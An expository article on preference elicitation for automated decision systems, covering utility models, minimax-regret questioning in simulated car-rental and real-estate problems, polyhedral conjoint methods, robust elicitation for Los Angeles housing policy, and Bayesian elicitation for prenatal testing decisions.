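# Preference elicitation for automated decision making: constraint-based methods and their limits

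## What preference elicitation is and what a recommendation assumes

Preference elicitation means asking a person or group questions to find out what they prefer, in order to make or recommend a decision. Decision analysts do this by interviewing their clients, and computer scientists have worked for decades on software that can conduct the interviews instead. In *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak call preference handling a core issue for any system that automates or supports decisions.

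Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (1997), in *A Constraint-Based Approach to Preference Elicitation and Decision Making*, explain why such software needs a model of the person as well as a model of the world. A decision problem has four parts: the current situation, the available actions, what each action leads to, and the decision maker's preferences. Their running example is a program that helps customers configure a personal computer. A programmer can write the first three parts once, because the same components fit together, and perform equally well, for every customer. But customers want different things from the machine, so the program has to ask each of them about their preferences.

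An elicitation system cannot ask a user to compare every pair of options. A machine with ten components and four choices for each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions, and about 550 billion pairs of versions. Even an efficient sorting method, in which each answer settles many other pairs, could need more than 19 million answers, and each additional component multiplies the number of versions by four. Asking for numbers instead of comparisons does not help much. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) says that users may have "neither the ability nor the patience" to supply full utility information.

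Most of that information would be useless for making a recommendation. The system doesn't need a customer's opinion of machines that do not exist, or her exact ranking of machines that are all worse than one already found. In constraint-based elicitation, the system therefore asks only a few questions, keeps every description of her preferences that fits the answers, and recommends an option that is good enough under all of those descriptions.

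### From preferences to numbers

The starting point is a preference relation, which holds between two options when a person finds the first at least as good as the second. If it holds in both directions, she is indifferent between them; if it holds in only one, she strictly prefers one of them. Decision theorists usually require the relation to be complete (she can rank every pair) and transitive (if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C). The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money.

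The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a utility function can represent any relation over finitely many options that meets both conditions, by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. If only the order of the numbers is meaningful, the utility is ordinal, and its averages can't be used to compare gambles. For example, a gamble with even odds on options of utility 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and one with even odds on options of utility 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

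Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the distances between the numbers. The encyclopedia's example of three holidays shows how to measure them with a procedure called the standard gamble. A person likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, so Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1. She then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and p is varied until she has no preference between the two. If that happens at p = 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary (a scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4), so the numbers cannot be compared between people. Two travellers can both put Bangkok at 3/4 even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities.

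Boutilier and colleagues say that a complete ordinal ranking would be enough to pick the best option when the result of every option is certain. They use cardinal utility because their systems stop asking questions early and so may recommend an option that isn't the best. A ranking doesn't measure how much the user would lose by that.

A million options still need a million numbers, unless the numbers have some structure. The usual shortcut describes each option by its attributes, such as speed or price, scores each attribute separately and adds up the results:

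u(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

In this additive model, vᵢ scores the i-th attribute from its worst level to its best, and the weight wᵢ expresses how much going from worst to best on that attribute counts. For the computer with ten components, the model replaces a million utilities with at most forty scores and ten weights. But it requires strong assumptions about the attributes' independence from one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

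### Two kinds of constraint, two kinds of question

The word "constraint" has two meanings in this field. A feasibility constraint restricts which options exist or are allowed. For example, a computer with a certain case cannot hold a certain graphics card. A preference constraint restricts which utility functions the buyer might have, based on an answer she gives, such as that speed counts for at least half. It rules out hypotheses about her preferences but doesn't rule out any computers. The feasible utility set contains all utility functions that agree with her answers so far, so "feasible" there means "still possible", not "available to buy".

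Which questions are worth asking depends on what is in stock. Suppose a customer prefers a fast processor to a slow one and a large screen to a small one. If the shop sells a fast machine with a large screen, she doesn't need to say anything more. If it doesn't, she has to give up one of them, and the right recommendation then depends on how much each is worth to her. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001) make the point more generally in *UCP-Networks*, where they note that separate preferences over two attributes identify the best and worst combinations but not the order of the two in between.

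A comparison query asks which of two options the person prefers. A bound query asks whether an option's utility is above a given number. Hardly anyone could answer that directly, so a bound query usually takes the form of a single step of the standard gamble. For example, a traveller might be asked to choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff. If she chooses Bangkok, its utility is at least 0.6, and she doesn't have to find her exact point of indifference. Health economists use the full procedure. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes a version in which a respondent chooses between living with a given state of health and taking a treatment that brings full health with probability p and instant, painless death otherwise.

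### One answer, worked through

Suppose a shop sells five laptops, and a buyer cares only about speed and battery life, each scored from 0 to 100. Let w be the weight the buyer gives to speed and 1 − w the weight the buyer gives to battery life. All the numbers are invented.

| Laptop | Speed | Battery | Utility | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 20 + 70w | above 0.625 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 70 − 10w | between 0.375 and 0.625 |
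| C | 35 | 85 | 85 − 50w | between 0.25 and 0.375 |
| D | 20 | 90 | 90 − 70w | below 0.25 |
| E | 50 | 60 | 60 − 10w | never |

Laptop E drops out before the first question. B beats it on both attributes and stays 10 points ahead whatever w is.

The system then uses a comparison query to ask whether the buyer prefers A or D, and she picks A. Her answer means that 20 + 70w ≥ 90 − 70w, so w ≥ 0.5. The feasible utility set shrinks from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0.5 to 1. This eliminates D. It also eliminates C, which the question did not mention, because no weight of 0.5 or more makes C the best laptop. Two laptops remain, although w is still known only roughly.

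The system could stop here and apply minimax regret, which recommends the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. That option is A, because A falls short of B by at most 10 points (at w = 0.5), while B can fall short of A by 30 (at w = 1). Or the system could use a bound query to find out whether w is above 0.7. A laptop with the highest speed and the worst battery has a utility of 100w, so the system can ask the buyer to choose between that laptop for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of a laptop that is best on both attributes and a 30% chance of one that is worst on both. If she takes the certain laptop, w is at least 0.7, and A is the best choice for every remaining weight, so the system can recommend A without knowing her exact weight.

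With more attributes the algebra does not change. A preference for x over y becomes

w₁[v₁(x₁) − v₁(y₁)] + … + wₙ[vₙ(xₙ) − vₙ(yₙ)] ≥ 0,

which is linear in the weights. With three weights that add up to 1, the feasible utility set is at first a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. With more weights it is a many-sided solid, and the cuts are flat planes. This makes the computation manageable. To find the most that one option could lose to another, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman maximise a linear function subject to linear constraints, a routine job for standard software, and repeat this for every ordered pair of options. Their procedure stops asking when the largest possible loss falls below a chosen threshold, or when no remaining question promises an improvement worth the trouble of answering it.

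Bounds on separate utilities are even easier to compute with, because each utility has its own lower and upper limit. Answers to comparison queries constrain utilities relative to one another, so Boutilier and colleagues need a more general method for them.

### What has to be true for the advice to be good

The inequalities follow from the answers, but whether the buyer should take the advice depends on six further assumptions. The ten cases, from rental cars to investment portfolios, test these assumptions in turn.

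A recommendation assumes that the buyer had a preference, w, before anyone asked, and that it will last. Some authors hold instead that people construct their overall preferences when they are asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who describes deciding as assigning weights to reasons rather than discovering them. On that view, a different question might have produced a different w. A person's preferences may also be incomplete. Asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids of Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, she may be unable to rank the two, yet not consider them equally bad. Tastes also change with age, habit and even blood sugar.

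Her answers must also reflect that preference correctly. Suppose the buyer's true weight is 0.3 and she clicked on A by mistake. The constraint w ≥ 0.5 now excludes her true weight, and the mistake will go unnoticed unless a later answer contradicts it. The system recommends A with a guarantee that she can lose at most 10 points, but at her true weight A is worth 41 and C is worth 70, so she loses 29.

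Such mistakes do happen, at least with gambles. In *Utility elicitation in adults and children for allergic rhinoconjunctivitis* (rhinoconjunctivitis is an allergy of the nose and eyes), some adults accepted a 100% risk of death for a treatment with no chance of helping them, probably because they were confused or in a hurry. *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* found that 139 of 144 young people completed a standard gamble and that 76% called it very easy. But completing a gamble is limited evidence of understanding it, since the adults who accepted certain death had completed their task too. People may also understand a question but change their answer for reasons of privacy or status.

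A recommendation also assumes that the model has the right form. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman give an example with two features in which the utility is 9 with both, 8 with neither, and 1 or 2 with only one. If the features are a dark jacket and dark trousers, these could be the preferences of someone who wants the two to match. No additive model can reproduce them, because it would have to give the two matching outfits the same total utility as the two mixed ones, and the totals here are 17 and 3. A more general form, generalised additive independence, scores small and possibly overlapping groups of attributes instead of single ones. It can express any utility function if the groups are large enough, but larger groups mean more numbers to ask about. Software built on the additive form may still fit weights to preferences that no weights can reproduce.

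The person must also accept the decision rule. After the buyer's first answer, an adviser using minimax regret would recommend laptop A. An adviser who knew that nine in ten such buyers put w near 0.55 would recommend B, because probabilities over utilities make the worst case matter less. Neither adviser has made a mistake, since they are applying different rules. Boutilier and colleagues report that some procurement clients have objected to advice that is merely good on average, because they want a guarantee that they are not missing out on much money. Other people would find that too cautious, and a system that applies either rule without asking makes the choice for its user.

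The discussion so far has assumed that everyone is honest. A buyer who wants a good laptop has no reason to lie to a program that is trying to find her one. But when several people's answers jointly determine an outcome, lying can help, as when a bidder gains by understating what an item is worth to her. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) studies such mechanisms alongside plain advice. The party asking the questions can also have an interest in the outcome. A shop that earns more on A than on B can favor A without falsifying anything, by stopping after the first question, when B might still be the better machine for this buyer.

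Last, a recommendation assumes that good advice should satisfy the buyer's preferences. Many philosophers and economists measure a person's welfare by how far she gets what she prefers, but that view has trouble with preferences that rest on false information. A buyer may put a high weight on speed because she believes that a faster processor will fix her stuttering video calls, when the fault lies with her internet connection. The inequality w ≥ 0.5 doesn't show whether the belief behind it is true. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* keeps the view but restricts it to informed preferences. The restriction is reasonable, but the adviser then has to work out what the buyer would want if she knew more. There is no easy method for doing this, and replacing her answer with the adviser's guess risks paternalism.

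## Renting a car: recommending from bounds on simulated customers' utilities

In 2006 Boutilier and colleagues tested their constraint-based elicitation methods on simulated customers of a car-rental agency. Each simulated customer is a program that holds a utility function and answers every question exactly as that function requires. This is a good first test because, without human error, it measures only how many answers the system needs and how fast it can compute with them.

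The rental problem has 26 attributes, such as the car's size and class, manufacturer, luggage space and safety features. Each has between two and nine possible values, which makes 61,917,360,000 combinations. Feasibility constraints rule out some of these (for instance, no luxury sedan has a four-cylinder engine). The system starts with rough lower and upper bounds on the customer's utilities and tightens them with bound queries until it can recommend a car without risking a large loss.

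### From limits to a recommendation

The example below shows the calculation for three cars with invented limits. The last two columns give each car's maximum regret after one further question.

| Car | Lowest utility | Highest utility | Maximum regret | After "no" | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| b | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Boutilier and colleagues define regret in three steps. The pairwise regret of choosing car x instead of car x′ is the most the customer could lose by it, over all utility functions u in the feasible utility set U:

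R(x, x′, U) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)]

They imagine an adversary who chooses, from the utility functions consistent with the customer's answers, the one that makes the recommendation as bad as possible. If the system recommends a, the adversary sets a to its lowest value and b to its highest, and the customer loses 8 − 4 = 4. If the system recommends b, the adversary sets b to its lowest value and a to its highest, and she loses 9 − 6 = 3.

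The maximum regret of a car is its pairwise regret against the worst rival that is actually available, and minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any available car achieves:

MR(x, U) = max over available x′ of R(x, x′, U)

MMR(U) = min over available x of MR(x, U)

Here the maximum regrets are 4, 3 and 7, so the system recommends b.

If a possible loss of 3 is too much, the system can ask whether the utility of a is above 6.5, the midpoint of its range. If the customer says no, the upper limit of a drops to 6.5. The system still recommends b, whose possible loss is now at most 1, relative to c. If she says yes, the lower limit of a rises to 6.5 and the system switches to a, whose possible loss is at most 8 − 6.5 = 1.5. Either answer cuts the possible loss by at least half. The system repeats this until minimax regret falls below a threshold, which can be zero for a customer who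 insists on the best car.

### Utility as a sum over small groups

With 62 billion cars the system can't keep a pair of limits for each one. Boutilier and colleagues therefore use the generalised additive form, which adds up one score for each group of attributes:

u(x) = f₁(x[1]) + f₂(x[2]) + … + f_K(x[K])

Here x[k] is the part of the description covering the k-th group. In the paper's second test problem, buying a house, one group represents the fact that a pool is useful only with a large yard and a fence, and another that a nearby park can make up for a small yard. The car problem has 36 groups of at most five attributes each. In the questioning experiments, these groups had a total of 150 scores, which are the utility parameters, but the paper gives 435 for the timing tests of the same problem.

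The economist Peter Fishburn showed that such a sum can represent a person's preferences if and only if she is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities within each group. For example, one gamble might give even odds of an all-dark or an all-light outfit, and another even odds of the two mixed outfits. The jacket and the trousers are each dark half the time in both gambles. A person who wants her clothes to match will still prefer the first gamble, so her jacket and trousers must share a group.

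Overlapping groups make the questions harder to interpret. Suppose one group contains the engine and the transmission, and another the transmission and the size of the car. Adding 5 to every score for an automatic in the first group and subtracting 5 from every score for an automatic in the second leaves each car's total unchanged. The customer's preferences therefore don't determine whether a particular score in the first group is above 10. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, say that earlier regret-based work had ignored this problem. They ask about one group at a time while holding the attributes that connect it to its neighbours at fixed reference values. Then they put the groups on a common scale by asking about two complete cars per group. Most questions still concern a single group, which helps because people struggle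 to weigh more than five or six attributes at once.

The 2006 experiments omit this extra step. Boutilier and colleagues note that it is unnecessary if the scores already share a unit, such as the money a customer would pay for a combination of features.

### Searching 62 billion cars

Finding the best car for a known utility function is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole-number values. A variable is 1 if the car has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. Feasibility constraints become inequalities. If L stands for a luxury sedan and F for a four-cylinder engine, L + F ≤ 1 excludes cars with both features. Standard software can solve such programs without going through the cars one by one.

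The group structure also makes regret easier to calculate. As long as each score has its own limits, the pairwise regret of two cars is the sum of its values in the separate groups, and a group in which both cars have the same features adds nothing. To compare two cars that differ only in their transmission, the software needs only the groups that contain the transmission, even if it knows little about the customer's taste in manufacturers.

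Minimax regret is still a harder problem, because the software has to protect each candidate against every available rival, and so the full program has one constraint per rival. Boutilier and colleagues get around this with constraint generation:

1. Start with a single rival and ignore all the others.
2. Find the car with the smallest maximum regret against the rivals on the list.
3. Search all available cars for the rival that makes this candidate look worst.
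4. If that rival causes more regret than step 2 allowed for, add it to the list and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, because the candidate is the minimax-regret choice.

With the three cars above, the list might start with a alone. The best choice against a is a itself, with an apparent regret of 0. Step 3 then finds that choosing a instead of b can lead to a regret of 4, so b joins the list. Against a and b, the best choice is b, with a regret of 3. No available car gives b a larger regret, so the procedure stops without adding c to the list.

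The software also needed few constraints in the much larger car-rental problem, where it used only 63 of the 62 billion possible and took 15 seconds. For the houses, with 47,775,744 combinations, it needed seven constraints and about half a second. Nothing guarantees such a short list, and on randomly generated problems the computing time grew exponentially with the number of attributes. But if the procedure stops early, it still provides limits on the true minimax regret. Step 2 always gives a lower limit, because the adversary can choose from only some of the rivals, and step 3 gives an upper limit. The software keeps its list of rivals after each of the customer's answers, since one answer seldom changes the problem much.

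### Which question to ask next

Boutilier and colleagues compare several strategies for choosing questions. The most cautious, halve largest gap, asks about the parameter whose limits are furthest apart and places the question at the midpoint. Let n be the number of parameters and m the sum of each group's widest gap. Minimax regret can never exceed m, because the available car with the highest upper limit can't be worth less than that limit minus m, and no rival can be worth more than the limit. Every n questions at least halve m, so minimax regret falls to ε or less after at most n log₂(m/ε) questions. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2005) point out in *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, the conference version of the work, that no other strategy can do better in the worst case.

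In practice the strategy wastes questions. In the three-car example, a and c both have a gap of 5, so it could equally ask whether c's utility is above 4.5. Whatever the answer, car b would remain the recommendation with a regret of 3, because that regret comes from how much better a might be.

The current-solution strategy avoids this by asking only about two cars, the current recommendation and the rival that causes its maximum regret. Of the parameters in these two cars' utilities, it picks the one with the widest gap and asks about the midpoint. In the example, it asks about a. An answer that raises the recommended car's lower limit or lowers the rival's upper limit reduces the regret between the two. The opposite answer may leave minimax regret unchanged. For instance, if the customer says that a is not above 6.5, the strategy next asks whether c is above 4.5, and a "yes" leaves b's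 regret at 1.

The optimistic-pessimistic strategy is similar but needs less computation, because it uses two ordinary searches and no regret calculation. One search finds the available car with the highest upper limit, which is a plausible rival. The other finds the car with the highest lower limit, which is a plausible recommendation. The strategy then asks about the widest gap in either car. In the three-car example, the two cars are a and b, so this strategy also asks about a.

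Boutilier and colleagues also describe a version of the current-solution strategy for comparison queries, in which the customer says whether she prefers the recommended car or its strongest rival. If she prefers the recommended car, the regret between the two drops to zero. They expected this version to work well but did not test it.

### What the simulations found

In each of 45 trials per problem, the experimenters drew a customer's utility function at random from within the starting limits. In one set of trials, all values between the limits were equally likely, and in another, values near the middle were more likely. The questioning software had no access to these probabilities. The table shows regret under the current-solution strategy for choosing questions, as a percentage of the highest attainable utility.

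| | Car rental | Real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 26 | 20 |
| Utility parameters | 150 | 100 |
| Minimax regret at the start | 18% | 40% |
| Minimax regret later | under 2% after 80 questions, near zero after about 160 | under 5% after about 120 questions |
| Computing time per question, current solution | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |
| The same with a time limit | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Optimistic-pessimistic | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

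These percentages are guaranteed upper limits, so the customer's actual loss may be smaller. The system reached the 2% guarantee for cars after only 80 questions, so it asked nothing about at least 70 of the 150 parameters. The theoretical bound on the number of questions is far looser. Reducing regret from 18% to 2% divides it by nine, so n log₂(m/ε) is at least 150 × log₂ 9, or about 475 questions.

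The five-second limit made the regret calculation approximate but did not make the questions noticeably worse. Optimistic-pessimistic did about as well as the current-solution strategy on the houses and very well on the cars. Its time of 0.1 seconds excludes the occasional regret calculation needed to decide when to stop. On problems small enough to try every possible next question, both strategies came close to the one that always picks the question with the largest average reduction in regret. Halve largest gap did poorly on the cars because, according to Boutilier and colleagues, it asks about combinations of features that no available car has.

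Eighty gambles are still a lot to ask of someone renting a car for a weekend. The researchers made the problems large to test the computation, and they concede that 160 questions may be too many for ordinary purchases, though reasonable when the stakes are high. More recently, *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) tries to shorten the process by assuming that each user cares about only a few of the many attributes and finding out which ones. It also lets users skip questions or stop early.

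The simulated customers also never made a mistake, and the method cannot detect one. Each bound query falls between the current limits, so either answer is consistent with everything the customer has said before. If she says by accident that a is not above 6.5, every later question about a will use a number below 6.5, and even correct answers will leave the upper limit at 6.5. As with the laptops, her real loss can then exceed the guaranteed maximum. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that their methods must become more robust to typical human errors before such tools can spread, and the 2005 version suggests letting users go back and change an answer.

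The experimenters also told the system which attributes belonged together, and every customer's utility function had exactly that structure. A real agency would have to identify the groups itself, and they may differ from customer to customer. Boutilier and colleagues left that problem open. So the simulations show that the questioning is efficient if the model is right and the answers are correct. Finding out how often both conditions hold for real customers would take tests with people.

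### Objections to the rule

Minimax regret has an odd property even when the customer answers every question without error. Suppose the system has narrowed a customer's preferences down to two possible utility functions. The agency at first offers only cars a and b, then adds c.

| Car | Utility under u₁ | Utility under u₂ | Maximum regret, a and b on offer | Maximum regret, all three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
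| a | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 10 | not on offer | 10 |

With two cars, the system recommends a, which can lose at most 4, over b, which can lose 6. After c is added, the system recommends b, although nothing about a or b has changed. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and many regard it as a serious fault. An agency could exploit it by listing a car it never expects to rent out in order to move customers from one of its other cars to another.

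A defender of the rule can answer that c is relevant because adding it raises what the customer gives up under u₂ by taking a from 4 to 10. That increase should count if a missed opportunity is a real loss, but not if only the car she ends up with matters. In the second case, one can maximise worst-case utility instead. That rule picks b from both lists, because b is never worth less than 4, and adding a third car never reverses its choice between the other two.

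But worst-case utility also has a weakness. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* that if the options can be blended in any proportion, a system that maximises worst-case utility gains nothing from asking questions when the answers are as unhelpful as possible. The proof does not apply to minimax regret, which is a good reason to use regret in a system that mainly asks questions.

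The other common criticism of minimax regret is that it is too cautious, because it gives an extremely unlikely utility function the same influence as a typical one. A Bayesian critic, who puts probabilities on whatever is unknown, would say that the system should estimate how likely each function is and recommend the car that is best on average. Leonard Savage, the statistician who introduced minimax regret, could not give it what he called a "categorical" defence.

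Boutilier and colleagues reply that they use the rule differently from the decision theorists who criticise it. Those critics discuss how a person should choose when she is unsure about the world, or how feelings of regret affect her choices. In elicitation, the system is uncertain about its user and can reduce that uncertainty by asking questions. It uses regret mainly to choose what to ask and to decide when it may stop. In the example with u₁ and u₂, the system only needs to ask whether the customer prefers a or c, so the reversal between a and b does not arise. If she says a, the system recommends a with no regret, and if she says c, it recommends c.

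They add that sensible probabilities over utility functions are hard to obtain and that calculating with them usually requires approximations. Maximum regret is also useful to people who have these probabilities, because if choosing a car loses at most 1 under every remaining utility function, the average loss is at most 1 whatever the probabilities are.

This reply is convincing as long as the customer keeps answering. Once regret is below a small threshold, the recommended car's utility is within that threshold of the best car's on the list, so it hardly matters which rule picked it. But if she stops after ten questions and regret is still high, the rule determines which car she gets, and both objections apply.

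### When the options change

A regret guarantee also depends on which cars are available. In the first three-car example, after the customer has said that her utility for a is not above 6.5, the system recommends b with a regret of 1. If someone else takes b before she reaches the desk, only a and c are left. Recommending a could then lead to a regret of up to 7 − 4 = 3, and recommending c to a regret of up to 6.5 − 2 = 4.5, so the best available guarantee is back at 3.

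This is a nuisance for a single rental, but it matters more when one set of answers must guide many later decisions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this criticism of minimax regret and adds that the method gives no advance limit on how many questions it will take to reach a given guarantee. Halve largest gap does have such a limit, but the faster strategies do not. The paper instead aims to learn the weights themselves to within a chosen error ε, because accurate weights remain accurate when the options change.

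Regret can also serve that aim if we measure it over all possible directions of preference instead of over the available options. Let u be the true weights and û the estimate, each scaled to length 1. The regret of the estimate is then 1 − u·û, which equals ‖u − û‖²/2, so an estimate with regret below ε²/2 is within ε of the true weights.

Market researchers also want the weights, since they often ask about products that no one has built yet. In conjoint analysis they show people descriptions of products and infer from their choices how much each feature counts. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, treat the feasible utility set as a polyhedron, a many-sided solid that each answer cuts. They try to choose questions that cut it through the middle, so that both answers are about equally likely, and at right angles to its longest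 axis, so that the remaining solid doesn't become long and thin. Finding the longest axis takes too long when the polyhedron has many dimensions, so they fit an ellipsoid to it and use the ellipsoid's longest axis. The two ends of that axis represent two sets of weights. For each set, the software designs the best product that the same budget allows, and the respondent chooses between the two products.

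The method did well in simulations where people differed a lot from one another and answered accurately, and a web survey of 354 respondents about executive education showed that it was workable in practice. Toubia and colleagues warned that it might be sensitive to wrong answers. The later paper *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* confirms that errors propagate from one question to the next and proposes a version that allows for them. Researchers are still extending the approach. For example, *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) handles utility curves of any shape, and *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) deals with people who distort probabilities. But *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate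 Nonlinear Utility* (2026) again assumes that every answer is free of error.

Halve largest gap is the special case of the polyhedral method in which the solid is a box. Because it did poorly on the car rental problem, Boutilier and colleagues conclude that polyhedral methods alone are unsuitable for recommending an existing product. Vayanos and colleagues found something similar on random test problems with simulated users. Their regret-based method reduced the worst guaranteed regret to 0.38 on average, where 1 is the regret before any question. Random questions reduced it to 0.77 and the polyhedral method to 0.82. The test measured the quality of one recommendation from a fixed list, but the polyhedral method chooses its questions to learn the weights, so this result doesn't make it a bad method.

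### Fixing the questions in advance

All the strategies so far wait for one answer before choosing the next question. That is impossible with a paper questionnaire, and undesirable if an agency wants to compare several people's answers to the same questions. Vayanos and colleagues instead choose the whole set of questions in advance, using robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up in the worst case. For each possible set, they consider every pattern of answers, find the recommendation with the smallest maximum regret for each pattern, and note the largest of these regrets. They then choose the set for which this largest regret is smallest. Ten questions with two possible answers each give 1,024 patterns, so they add patterns only as needed, much as constraint generation adds rivals. They also allow the answers to be somewhat inconsistent, up to a fixed total.

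Their application is allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. When they wrote, more than 66,000 people in the area were homeless on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials disagree about how to balance the number of people who stay housed against fairness between groups when deciding who gets a unit first. Stating exact weights for these aims is hard, but an official can usually say which of two policies is better.

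The researchers used records of 22,165 single adults from 16 communities to build 25 possible policies. Each policy is a small decision tree that assigns people to long-term supported housing, short-term rental help or services only, based on their answers to a standard assessment. Seventeen attributes describe each policy. One is the expected number of people still housed after a year, two measure how easy the policy is to understand, and the other fourteen concern fairness by race, age and gender. The outcomes are estimates because nobody had tried the policies.

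One well-chosen question left less worst-case regret than ten random questions did on average. When the system adapted its questions to the answers, seven questions were enough to find the best of the 25 policies for each of 50 simulated officials, as long as the officials answered consistently. When their answers were somewhat inconsistent, the system always found a policy among the official's top six. Vayanos and colleagues had spoken with policy-makers at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority about what they wanted from an allocation policy, but had not yet asked them these questions.

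## Prenatal testing: putting probabilities on a patient's utilities

Minimax regret ignores how common each set of preferences is, even when there is good evidence about it. Medical researchers often have such evidence because they collect patients' utilities to weigh the costs and benefits of new treatments. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, turned one of these collections into a prior, the probabilities a system assigns to possible utility functions before it asks any questions. In this approach, called Bayesian elicitation, the system updates the probabilities after every answer and recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

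The test case is a pregnant woman deciding whether to be tested for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome and, once she knows the result, whether to end the pregnancy. The model includes the two tests available at the time, amniocentesis and chorionic villus sampling. Both raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. A miscarriage or termination may also make a later pregnancy less likely.

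An outcome in this model combines the type of test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she later has a successful pregnancy. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes, and more than 70 remain after removing the impossible and very rare ones. A full standard gamble takes several questions per outcome, so few patients would complete the interview. The best choice in the model depended heavily on the individual woman's utilities, especially how she felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, but doctors often avoided eliciting these utilities by recommending a test to every woman over 35.

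### From 51 women to a prior

The prior came from 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal diagnosis and had given their utilities for an earlier study. For each outcome, Chajewska and colleagues fitted a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, to the women's utilities. They also wanted to include correlations between the utilities for different outcomes. A woman's utilities for two outcomes involving Down's syndrome are probably related, so one answer could inform the system about both. But 51 women were too few to estimate these correlations reliably, so they treated the outcomes as independent in the experiments.

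Making a recommendation from such a prior is easy. A strategy is a complete plan, such as having amniocentesis and ending the pregnancy only if the result is positive. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, so averaging over the prior only requires each outcome's mean utility. The system can treat these means as the patient's own utilities and find the strategy with the highest expected utility.

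### What a question is worth

Suppose a clinic can offer option a or option b. For 70% of patients (type 1), a is worth 10, and for the other 30% (type 2) it is worth 0. Option b is worth 6 to everyone. If the clinic asks nothing, a is better on average, because its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, compared with 6 for b. Under minimax regret, the clinic would choose b, because b is at most 4 worse than the alternative, while a can be 6 worse.

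If a question reveals the patient's type for certain, type 1 gets a and type 2 gets b, and the average rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The increase of 1.8 is the question's expected value of information. In general, for a question q with possible answers r,

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × (expected utility of the best option after r) − (expected utility of the best option now).

Now suppose that patients of both types answer correctly only 90% of the time.

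| Answer | Probability of the answer | Chance that she is type 1 | Expected utility of a | Expected utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Type 1" | 0.66 | 0.955 | 9.55 | 6 |
| "Type 2" | 0.34 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6 |

The clinic still follows the answer, and the average is 0.66 × 9.55 + 0.34 × 6 = 8.34, so the question is worth 1.34. If patients were right less than about 61% of the time, the clinic would do better to recommend *a* whatever they said. The question would then be worth nothing, because a question only has value if some answer to it would change the recommendation.

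The prenatal system uses bound queries, in which the patient says whether her utility for some outcome is above a number s. The next query is often about a different outcome. There are infinitely many possible values of s, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable one is always a point where two strategies have equal expected utility. For example, suppose that testing has an expected utility of 0.80 + 0.10u, where u is the patient's utility for one possible outcome, and that not testing has an expected utility of 0.86. The two are equal at u = 0.6. Asking whether u is above 0.6 separates the women who should have the test from those who shouldn't, while asking about 0.3 would leave some women who shouldn't have the test grouped with those who should.

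The system looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a safe option is worth 7 to every patient, while a risky one is worth 10 to patients who have both of two traits and 0 to everyone else. The traits are independent, and each has a probability of one half. Learning that a patient has one trait raises the risky option's expected utility only to 5, which is still below 7, so asking about one trait alone is worth nothing. Asking about both is worth 0.75, because a quarter of patients have both traits and gain 3 each. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) takes such combinations into account by treating elicitation as a sequential decision problem. Chajewska and colleagues considered the full calculation intractable.

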